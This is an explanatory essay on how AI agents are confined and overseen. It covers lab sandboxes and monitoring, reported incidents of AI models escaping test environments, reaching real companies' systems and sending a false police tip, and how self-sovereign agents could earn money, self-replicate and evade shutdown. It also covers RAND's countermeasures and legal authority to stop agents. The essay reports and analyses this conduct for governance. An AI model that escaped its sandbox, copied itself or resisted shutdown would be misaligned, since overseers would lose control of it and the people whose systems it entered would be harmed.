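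Even a perfect check can enforce only the rules somebody wrote. Ten payments of £500 to the same fraudster would all pass unless the company had also capped the total. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* calls deciding what to check a fundamental challenge that external enforcement does not remove.

### What the laboratories do now

Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An outside partner's misconfigured environment had left internet access open, and Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems, mistaking them for part of a simulation. The company has since added a classifier, a program that checks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

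Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself. Before testing begins, the organisation should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. Prompts should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than claim that it has no access, because if the claim is false, the model has a reason to doubt that anything it finds is real.

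In October Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported. The ban will last until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

OpenAI reached a similar position for training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not think alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. Its frontier models now train offline behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If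 monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically and the system alerts security staff. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

OpenAI loosens a model's confinement well before releasing it to the public. Once employees start using the model for their own work, it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more heavily on alignment and monitoring from then on. An agent held in custody after doing harm would presumably stay under the research rules, which are much stricter than those for internal use.

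### Whether the walls hold

After testing GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, the security company Trail of Bits concluded that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to confine an agent that is good at hacking. Schneier (2026) wrote of such confinement in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, "It won't work". OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack its strengthened training environment, the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

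Those tests were meant to find holes and close them before training resumed, so each escape also made the environment somewhat safer. But on 20 September, after OpenAI had spent about two months hardening its systems, a research model gained limited internet access during training. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

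Anthropic's engineers reported in May that the standard containers and virtual machines in its products had held, and that the failures had occurred in parts the company built itself. In August, automated monitors searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox to reach something outside, although models had made use of configuration mistakes.

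The two sets of findings are compatible. Anthropic's record in May came mostly from products in ordinary use, where the agent usually has no reason to attack its own container. Trail of Bits and OpenAI studied what happens when a skilled agent does attack it. Anyone confining an agent because it broke into a company should plan for such an attack. They should also expect mistakes in setting up the container, since Anthropic's models reached real systems through an environment that nobody had closed off.

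In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reviews the same events and says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His account of OpenAI's failure concerns its staff as much as its sandbox. He writes that an internal team saw an agent posting to the improvised message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted only on 4 and 5 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the package store, and it then rebuilt the store without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. Green thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

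Extra layers of confinement help most when they fail for different reasons. If a cell has three layers that each fail independently in one run out of 100, an agent escapes about once in a million runs, and the chance of an escape in 100,000 runs is roughly 10 per cent. If a single flaw opens two of the layers together, an agent escapes once in 10,000 runs, or about ten times in 100,000. Large tests do involve numbers like these, and the July agents made matters worse by telling one another what they had found. Keeping confined agents from communicating may therefore help as much as adding another layer.

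### Noticing in time

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories quickly tightened restrictions after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Both containment and control depend on that ability.

A false tip to the police illustrates Verma's point, because the agent that sent it did not have to escape from anything. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the form there to claim that it might have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging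 in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid using forms.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because it had been flagged as spam and no detective followed it up. But the sandbox, the network rules and a permission check built on the same instructions would not have blocked it, so only somebody reading the records could have caught it.

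Other delays have been longer. When Anthropic searched its records in July for cases of models reaching real systems, it missed a set of transcripts, and it did not find a fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations affected by the three incidents disclosed in July had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them.

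Detection within a laboratory can be much faster when monitoring runs live. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In a later test, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but a replay can only test for misconduct that somebody has already found.

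In the September incident, by OpenAI's account, monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the job did not stop for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. That is a long delay, given that the July agents went from one Hugging Face server to control of several clusters in under 13 hours. Control Room should greatly shorten the delay in stopping a job. Its 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene, however, so it would not have helped with a police tip that nobody had noticed.

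### The price in usefulness

Anthropic says the container on its website has a minimal "blast radius", meaning the most damage an agent could do, but that "the ceiling on what Claude can do" is minimal too. Claude has no lasting workspace there and cannot see the user's own files. Most ways to make a cell safer also make the agent less useful, because it needs the same access to do useful work as to do harm.

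| What the agent can reach | Work it can still do | Harm still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (cold storage) | None | Someone steals or restarts it |
| Only files placed in a sealed cell | Analyse documents, write and test code | Misleading results, attacks on the cell itself |
| Approved websites and services | Look things up, install software, use some online tools | Anything those services allow |
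| A company's live data, without changing it | Answer questions about current business | Leaks, if it also has a way to send data out |
| Live data and systems it can change | Much of an employee's computer work | Lost data, fraudulent payments, broken services |

Some steps reduce an agent's usefulness more than others. Moving from the last row to the one above it would make a programming agent nearly useless, but it has almost no effect on an agent that answers questions. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent far more widely if it can read a database but not write to it. Isolation can also save users effort. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked network access by default, users saw 84 per cent fewer permission requests, because Claude could act freely inside the sandbox without asking.

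Strong isolation still makes AI systems harder to run. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, with many jobs still paused in August, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Anthropic found that when it ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, any fault in starting the machine made the product unusable. It therefore moved the program that directs Claude's work outside the machine and kept only code execution inside.

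These costs make it hard to justify running an agent in custody unless somebody needs to learn something from it. Cold storage costs little more than a hard drive and a guard, while a sealed agent needs its own monitors and a hardened machine, and its work is unlikely to cover that expense. A sealed cell also has limited value for research. Anthropic's agents may have attacked real companies because they still believed they were in a simulation. An agent in a sealed cell would be right to believe that, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do with live access.

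When people want an agent's work, they face the opposite pressure, to give it more access. Anthropic's engineers wrote in May that a year earlier they would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. By then such access was routine, and they explained that the benefit lost by leaving capable agents idle had grown large enough to outweigh much of the risk.

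## Reaching agents that no owner controls

Sandboxes and kill switches work only for someone who controls the computers an agent runs on, as OpenAI did in July. A self-sovereign agent would rent computers itself, perhaps from several companies that didn't know what they were hosting, and there might be no owner to order it stopped. Authorities could then attack the machines wherever they were, or make it harder for the agent to earn and spend money.

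### How an agent could support itself

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list four properties of a self-sovereign agent. It would work without real-time supervision, obtain and spend its own resources, copy or move itself between computers, and change its methods as conditions changed. They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages. An ordinary agent today depends for its accounts and computing on someone else, who can shut it down. An agent that paid its own bills would still depend on a particular host. If it could also set up copies with other hosts, closing one account would no longer end it. If it could rewrite its own tools as well, it could adapt when platforms tried to block it.

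The agent would keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money, so the agent wouldn't need a bank account or proof of identity. It could earn by freelancing, trading or publishing. Some services that sell access to language models already accept cryptocurrency, as do some server hosts. After saving enough, the agent would rent another server, transfer its code, keys and memory, and start a copy, which would earn money and copy itself in turn.

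An agent doesn't need its own copy of a model's weights, because it can pay a model company for each request. An agent that does this is easier to stop, since the company can refuse to serve it.

To last, the agent must on average earn at least as much as it spends on running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and transactions, and redoing failed work. New copies must also start faster than people shut copies down. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every 20 days and survives for 25 days. The number of copies then grows by about 1 per cent a day and doubles in roughly ten weeks. If copies survive for only 15 days, the number halves about every six weeks. Authorities therefore don't have to catch every copy at once if they can find copies sooner or slow the copying.

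Qu and colleagues saw four remaining barriers in March 2026. In tests, agents could earn more than they cost on single tasks, but nobody had shown that they could do so for long in real markets. Online platforms use identity checks and puzzles to detect automated accounts, and often ban them. Attackers can plant text that an agent mistakes for instructions, and could use it to empty the agent's wallet. Prices and rules also change, and an agent that rewrites itself in response may break something that used to work. Better models will probably help agents resist planted instructions and adapt to change, but people can keep or tighten the platforms' bans however capable agents become.

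Somebody may also create such an agent on purpose. Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. A developer could do so for profit. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of the agent has its own wallet and sends part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. Investigators would at least have those payments to trace.

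### Infrastructure that nobody can override

An agent that rents servers from ordinary companies is still under those companies' control. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes technologies that could remove even this control. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, which many computers run and check together. Nobody, including the person who launched it, can alter or end the program unless its code allows that. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, and the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside it. Some networks pay members of the public in digital tokens for lending out their processors. An agent could keep its keys and weights in a sealed processor on a stranger's machine and pay for the machine through a smart contract.

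Hu and Rong mainly argue that such an agent's independence would come from its infrastructure, not from the law or exceptional intelligence. They cite Spore.fun, a platform where AI agents create new agents and each one issues a token to fund itself. Even the person who deploys an agent there cannot control it or shut it down alone. Responsibility is hard to assign because the designers, the hardware providers, the people who govern the blockchain and the token buyers each contribute only a part.

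Truth Terminal shows how much money such projects can attract. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, began it as performance art and let it run a social media account, which it used to obtain $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters launched a token that was briefly worth $1 billion. But Qu and colleagues note that most of these agents have only one source of income, usually novelty tokens, so a change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

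"Impossible to override" is also true only in a narrow sense. A sealed processor prevents its owner from tampering with an agent, but the owner can still unplug the machine. The agent survives only if another machine has its keys and can take over. Blockchains are far too slow and expensive to run a large language model, so the model always needs processors that somebody owns. Hu and Rong treat resistance to intervention as a matter of degree, and for most agents it means that many people would have to act together to intervene.

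### Attacking the machines

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, examines what a government could do if an AI had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe. It covers only options with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

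The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, a pulse induces 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulses could wreck power grids and telecommunications, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups, people would have lost the systems they needed to fight it.

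Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer considers in three ways:

- The largest networks could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between them. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but the government would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and many are abroad.
- The government could disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most websites reachable for about a day, though, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
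- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges and many private links besides.

An internet shutdown could disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the industrial systems that run critical infrastructure. It also wouldn't remove the AI from any machine it already occupied, and people would have to coordinate the search for those machines without the internet.

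The last option is to send software after the AI. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same computers and use up the processing power the AI needed, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, but they are speculative. The vermin would also take processing power from the computers' owners, and a built-in kill switch might help the rogue AI defeat them. A hunter might need so much independence to succeed that people could no longer control it. However, its makers could give it whole data centres, which could be a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to find computing power wherever it could.

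Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. Even if one did work, using it against an agent committing fraud from a rented server would be far out of proportion to the offence. Vermeer notes that when authorities can identify a specific target, something like a local power cut would probably work better. An agent with copies in a dozen countries could survive that too, so exclusion is the more realistic measure for most offenders.

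### Blacklists, frozen accounts and payment limits

A bank can refuse an agent's payment without knowing where the agent runs. Ball's proposed blacklist relies on this, and institutions would also freeze a criminal agent's assets. He would also restrict self-sovereign agents that had broken no law. They might not be allowed to buy real estate, and only agents connected to a responsible human might be allowed to operate construction equipment. Ball's example is an agent that buys up the houses on his block and bulldozes them. He also thinks nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing anonymously.

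Freezing assets works best when somebody other than the agent holds them. A bank can lock an account, and the companies behind some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze tokens they issued. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin in a wallet whose key only the agent has, although an exchange can refuse to convert it into ordinary money. Leibo and colleagues compare seizing an agent's capital to arresting a ship, in which a court holds and may sell the vessel because its owner is out of reach. The main limitation is that a court can seize an agent's money only if the money passes through a company that will obey the court, just as it can arrest a ship only in a port where its orders apply.

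The August 2026 workshop considered payment controls with a broader aim. Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents could build up wealth faster than regulators can notice, either on a criminal's instructions or on their own initiative. They suggest requiring agents to pass compliance checks before making transactions, limiting the kinds of transaction they can make, and having banks agree on procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. These controls could prevent an agent from becoming rich enough to be hard to stop, whereas Ball's blacklist takes effect after a crime.

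Ball would give ownerless agents IDs of their own, while the workshop's registry would exclude them because no person is responsible for them, even if they had done nothing wrong.

### Why the cost of computing matters

Most software costs almost nothing to run once written, so a computer virus can copy itself a million times without earning any money. Large language models need expensive processors and a lot of electricity, and Ball calls this need the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. An agent that has to buy computing must find customers and a supplier, and any of these businesses could refuse to deal with it.

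Exclusion can therefore work without being complete, because it only has to make the agent unprofitable. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. Running that model around the clock costs about $168 a week. An agent with the same earnings would have about $32 left over, ignoring its other expenses, and would need more than five weeks to save enough to run a copy of itself for a week. If a blacklist forced it to use a less scrupulous provider that charged 10 per cent more, the surplus would fall to about $15 and saving would take about 12 weeks. If the provider charged 20 per cent more, the agent would lose money and eventually stop.

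A more profitable agent could easily pay such a surcharge, but Ball expects competition to push the price of ordinary online work down until it barely covers an agent's costs. That would make many agents vulnerable to exclusion. He expects it would also push them into crimes with higher margins, such as theft or using people's secrets against them.

Agents may also be able to steal computing instead of buying it. Earlier models were not close to doing this without help. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the steps of self-replication, and found no credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the steps. This had changed by October 2026. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices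 such as television boxes. A model with nine billion weights, which is small by current standards, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

Models with up to 30 billion weights still made mistakes when they carried out all the steps of replication in sequence, but GLM-5.2, a more capable Chinese model, could complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests, so real devices would be harder to take over.

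An agent running on hijacked devices would pay no rent, so closing its accounts would have little effect on its survival. But the devices could run only small models, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. Owners could remove the agent by repairing or replacing their devices, though no central operator could do this for all of them. Exclusion is therefore most useful against capable agents that need a lot of computing, and it may do little to stop small ones from spreading like a virus.

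### Penalties short of a ban

A ban is a severe response to a first mistake, and a service that can only ban agents may hesitate to act at all. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) presents a more gradual system for a shared store of knowledge that agents write and review, somewhat like Wikipedia. An agent that breaks the rules first gets a warning. Further violations lead to a limit on how often it can act, then to the loss of privileges, and eventually to a ban. Serious violations count for more. Many agents remember nothing between sessions, so a warning may not change what they do. The system therefore enforces the limits itself and publishes each agent's status for its operator to check.

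Johnson treats broken agents separately. An agent that submits duplicates or votes at random because of a software bug goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. This is milder than the isolation that OpenAI imposed on its research model, because the agent keeps running. The faults don't count towards a ban, but an agent that isn't repaired within a time limit faces the ordinary penalties. Errors caused by a bug tend to be random, so the system treats errors that favour one side as a sign of sabotage, though a careful saboteur could make its errors look random.

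The system also notifies the operator, who is supposed to fix the agent. A self-sovereign agent has no operator, so if it couldn't repair itself, the quarantine would only postpone the penalties. Johnson simulated the knowledge base with 100 agents but didn't include the sanctions, and there is no evidence yet that they work.

Other penalties target a particular ability. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers agents that secretly cooperate, for example to fix prices. A platform could disable the channel they use to communicate, remove their access to shared memory, or withdraw a tool. It could also restrict whom they deal with. The mildest restriction puts an agent in a probationary pool with few trading partners and closer scrutiny. A harsher one removes it for a fixed period, and repeat offenders are removed permanently.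 The World Bank already imposes similar penalties on companies. For example, it barred the contractor Colas Madagascar for two years for collusion and fraud.

These penalties fit the offence better than a blacklist does. If two agents fix prices through private messages, a platform could block the messages and let the agents go on trading. But a platform can withdraw only the services it provides, so agents that run on their own servers can open another channel that the platform cannot monitor. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer could change 1 per cent of a sanctioned model's weights and present the result as a new model.

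*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes permissions that shrink and recover automatically. Each agent would be on a legal register, with machine-readable contracts that state what it may do, how much it may spend and how many copies it may make. If an agent made unexpected copies or unusual outgoing connections, the system would narrow its permissions before it had broken any rule. If a group of agents referred more decisions to the person responsible for it than that person could review, the system would narrow the group's permissions, or stop it from making copies, until the person had caught up.

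Their system also relies on other participants to refuse service to unregistered agents. A government department would reject a claim from an agent without a valid credential. A registered agent could not pass on requests for an unregistered copy, and its contract could require it to report any unregistered agents it met. This spreads enforcement across everyone who deals with agents, and nobody has to find the computer an offending agent runs on. The system works poorly if many potential participants stay out, because unregistered agents can trade with them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their design prevents someone from copying an open-weight model onto outside hardware. The design only reduces what the copy can obtain from participants.

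### Where excluded agents would go

An agent that loses access to one service will look for another, and nearly every form of exclusion has a known way around it.

| Measure | Who has to cooperate | What an agent could do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freezing accounts | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Keep funds in a wallet whose key only it holds |
| Refusing to rent it servers | Cloud companies in many countries | Use an unregulated provider, or break into devices |
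| Refusing it access to a model | The companies that run the model | Run weights that anyone can download |
| Barring it from physical equipment | Manufacturers and site owners | Pay a person to do the work |

The last of these is already possible, because a platform called RentAHuman lets agents hire people for tasks in the physical world.

Hadfield and colleagues are particularly concerned about cryptocurrency. It has few barriers to entry and little oversight, it doesn't require users to identify themselves, and nobody can reverse a fraudulent payment. If banks are too strict, they may drive agents towards it, and regulators would then see less of what the agents were doing. One remedy they suggest is for AI companies to train their models to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to. This would cost much less than checking the identity of everyone in the economy.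 But it depends on the developer, and someone who wanted to release a self-sovereign agent could give the instruction or retrain an open-weight model to ignore the rule.

A cloud company that obeys a blacklist loses business to foreign rivals that don't, and an agent can move between countries in the time it takes to copy a file. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can affect how common self-sovereign agents are but cannot prevent them from existing, and that even a few could do great harm.

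Reducing the number of agents that no owner controls would be worth a lot even if some remained. Police freeze bank accounts even though some criminals use cash. An agent that can deal only in cryptocurrency has fewer customers, pays more for services and is easier to cheat because it cannot sue. Displacement is a decisive objection to exclusion only if the agents that remain do more harm than exclusion prevents.

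### Whether lawful agents should keep their access

Ball thinks a total ban on self-sovereign agents, which have no owner, would force those that existed to live by crime because they could not work legally. He compares the ban to the US War on Drugs, which in his view made the harms of the drug trade worse. He would instead let lawful agents keep their access to the economy and exclude only those that break the law. The threat of losing that access would then deter agents from crime, provided they respond to it. Ball also hopes that lawful agents would do useful work very cheaply, because they would need only enough income to keep running.

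This probably concedes too much, because an agent that is lawful today may not stay lawful. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maintain its income may drift into crime when crime pays better, even if its creator never intended that. By then it could have savings and copies in several countries, all acquired legally.

Allowing ownerless agents also makes enforcement harder. If the law requires every agent to have a responsible owner, a cloud company can refuse any agent that cannot name one. If ownerless agents may rent servers too, the company has to check whether each one is on the blacklist, and a new copy of a criminal agent with a new ID won't be on it.

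The comparison with drugs is also weak because customers of ownerless agents have a legal substitute. Someone who wants a blog post or a piece of software can hire an agent that has an owner, so a ban would deprive them of very little, and most of the lawful demand would move to owned agents. People who want heroin have no such option, and prohibition leaves a large demand for illegal sellers to meet.

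Ball's case for coexistence also rests on his belief that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. A commenter on his article found it "outrageous" that people at AI companies keep calling such an outcome inevitable when they are the ones endangering humanity. Ball could be right that some agents will get loose under any law, but the law might still affect how many do, and that number matters a great deal here.

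Suppose that 1,000 self-sovereign agents would exist if the law tolerated them, and that 100 of them would be criminals. A ban deprives most of them of income, but 150 survive through crime. That is 50 more criminal agents than without the ban, so Ball is right that banning them increases crime. If only 60 survive, the ban has reduced crime. The result depends on how many agents can cover their computing costs through crime alone, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Ball says he is highly uncertain how much crime to expect from agents.

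Under Hadfield and colleagues' requirement, a person or company could register as the principal of an agent that already operates without an owner, provided it had been working lawfully, and take responsibility for what it did from then on. The agent could keep its customers, but it would no longer be self-sovereign.

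## Legal authority to confine an agent

In July, OpenAI stopped its own software on its own computers, and Hugging Face shut intruders out of its own servers. No court or government ordered any of this confinement, and a company needs no special legal authority for either step. Legal authority matters when the person or company able to stop an agent refuses to, or when the agent has no owner.

Current law gives officials no way to address an order to the agent itself. As *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) explains, modern law always addresses its commands to human beings. The law regulates companies and states through the people who act for them, and an animal can act but cannot break the law. Anyone who wants an agent confined today must therefore seek an order against a person or company, or have property seized.

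### The agent as property or product

Police with a warrant can take a computer that someone used in a crime, along with any agent stored on it. A judge decides whether to issue the warrant, which binds whoever holds the machine. The owner can go to court to get the machine back, but the agent, like a seized car, has no standing to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues note that even when a court proceeds against a thing, such as a ship, the case is really about the legal relations between people and the thing.

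The legal basis for seizing a machine is weaker if no human meant any harm. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, and the main US federal law on computer intrusion punishes people who break in intentionally. Investigators can rarely rule out a human culprit on the first day, so they would probably get a warrant. If they later found that the agent had acted on its own initiative, the government would find it harder to justify keeping the machine permanently.

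Seizing one server also does nothing about copies elsewhere. A closer precedent for an agent copied across many machines comes from 2021, when a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete malicious programs from hundreds of privately owned mail servers without first asking the owners. Hackers had left the programs there as back doors. But the FBI knew where each program was stored, and the programs could not react, whereas an agent that noticed its copies disappearing might move the others.

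A victim can ask a civil court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, without waiting for the police. Suppose an agent on rented servers keeps breaking into a shop's customer records. A US federal court could order the operator to stop the break-ins, and the order would also bind a hosting company that knew about the order and kept helping the operator. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the other side. It normally lasts up to 14 days.

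The victim doesn't always need to know who the operator is. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unnamed controllers of a network of hijacked computers, and the court ordered Verisign to disable more than 270 internet domains they were using. Microsoft could assume that somebody controlled the network, but a self-sovereign agent might have no operator, in which case its victim would have to sue the hosting company directly.

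The European Union has a power that fits agents better, because it treats them as products. Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A national market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that polices unsafe goods, must evaluate such a system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall can include disabling a system already in use, which is close to suspension. If the operator does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

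Article 93 gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models, which most agents run on. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that doesn't comply. Both articles bind companies, and only companies can contest decisions made under them.

Neither power would have helped much in July, even if it had already applied. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the model that drove the attack was unreleased. Article 79 also depends on the system breaking a rule in the Act, and legislators have postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

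The US government has no general power to recall an AI system, but it has improvised with export controls. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used them in about June to temporarily cut off access to new Anthropic models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), posted by the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, identified the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the concern as their hacking ability. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they can keep people from using a model but are poorly suited to stopping an agent that is already running on its developer's own computers.

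### The agent as a bearer of duties

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece posted by Lieu's office, points out that a human who did what the July agents did would have committed a felony. The agents committed no crime because they have no legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those it imposes on people, and require developers to build agents that obey those duties.

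They call an entity with legal duties a "legal actor", whether or not it has any rights. A legal actor need not be a legal person, and they don't argue that agents should be persons. They focus mainly on future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that loyalty to its principal isn't enough, because a loyal agent may become what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when doing so helps its principal. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop the car. Making principals liable for their agents gives a henchman some reason to obey the law, but that reason disappears when it expects to get away with the crime. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal instruction even then.

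Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is unnecessary now that models can read statutes, look up cases and reason about both. Under their proposal, agents could take some legal risks, as people do, and would not have to obey every law perfectly. The important duties would come from areas such as criminal and constitutional law. They consider the case for requiring agents to follow the law strongest when agents do the work of government officials, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being held to account afterwards.

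The proposal would give courts a new ground for confinement. A travel company's agent might break into a rival's booking system to find cheaper fares, even though nobody at the company intended this or could have foreseen it. At present, that may not be a crime. If the agent had a legal duty not to break in, a court could find a violation without first determining what the company's staff knew.

*Law-Following AI* outlines enforcement measures that apply mostly to people. Those who develop or use henchmen could face fines and lawsuits, and anyone who wanted to deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting might first have to show a regulator that it follows the law. The measure closest to confinement is the suggestion that technical mechanisms could keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. This exclusion could apply to an agent that had not yet done anything wrong. The agent would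 have duties but no rights, so any challenge to the exclusion would have to come from its principal, if it had one.

Instead of giving the agent duties of its own, a legislature could fine any company whose agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. If the owner is solvent, the result would be much the same. Giving the agent its own duties adds more when the owner is immune, as a government may be, or when the agent has no owner.

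The bigger difficulty is making agents obey. Many of the July agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, so recognising a rule doesn't guarantee obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default and treat the problem as part of alignment. If developers solve it, courts will seldom need to confine agents. Otherwise, a legal duty gives a court a reason to stop an agent but no new way to do it.

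### The agent as a company

A state that creates a legal person can also end it, which is part of the appeal of giving agents a corporate form. Arbel and colleagues propose this with their A-corps, and there have been similar proposals in Argentina and Delaware. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, currently requires a corporation's directors to be human. Its attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers.

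A company is in a much stronger legal position than a piece of property because it can hire lawyers, contest a case and appeal in its own name. An agent that ran a company could presumably use the company's money to defend the company, and so indirectly itself.

Dissolving the company ends its legal existence but leaves the software running. The agent could no longer sign enforceable contracts, and banks would close the company's accounts, so the effect would resemble exclusion. But an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet and servers abroad could keep operating.

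Winding up a company could put a dangerous agent back into use. A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years to settle debts and lawsuits, and somebody has to sell its assets. If those include the agent's weights and state, the seller will want the best price, which may come from a buyer who intends to run the agent. A law on AI companies would therefore need to let the court withhold the agent from the sale and send it to cold storage.

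Lawmakers in several US states have moved to deny AI legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from owning property or serving as company officers, and make their owners and users responsible for harm the systems cause. Idaho and Utah already prohibit recognising AI as a legal person.

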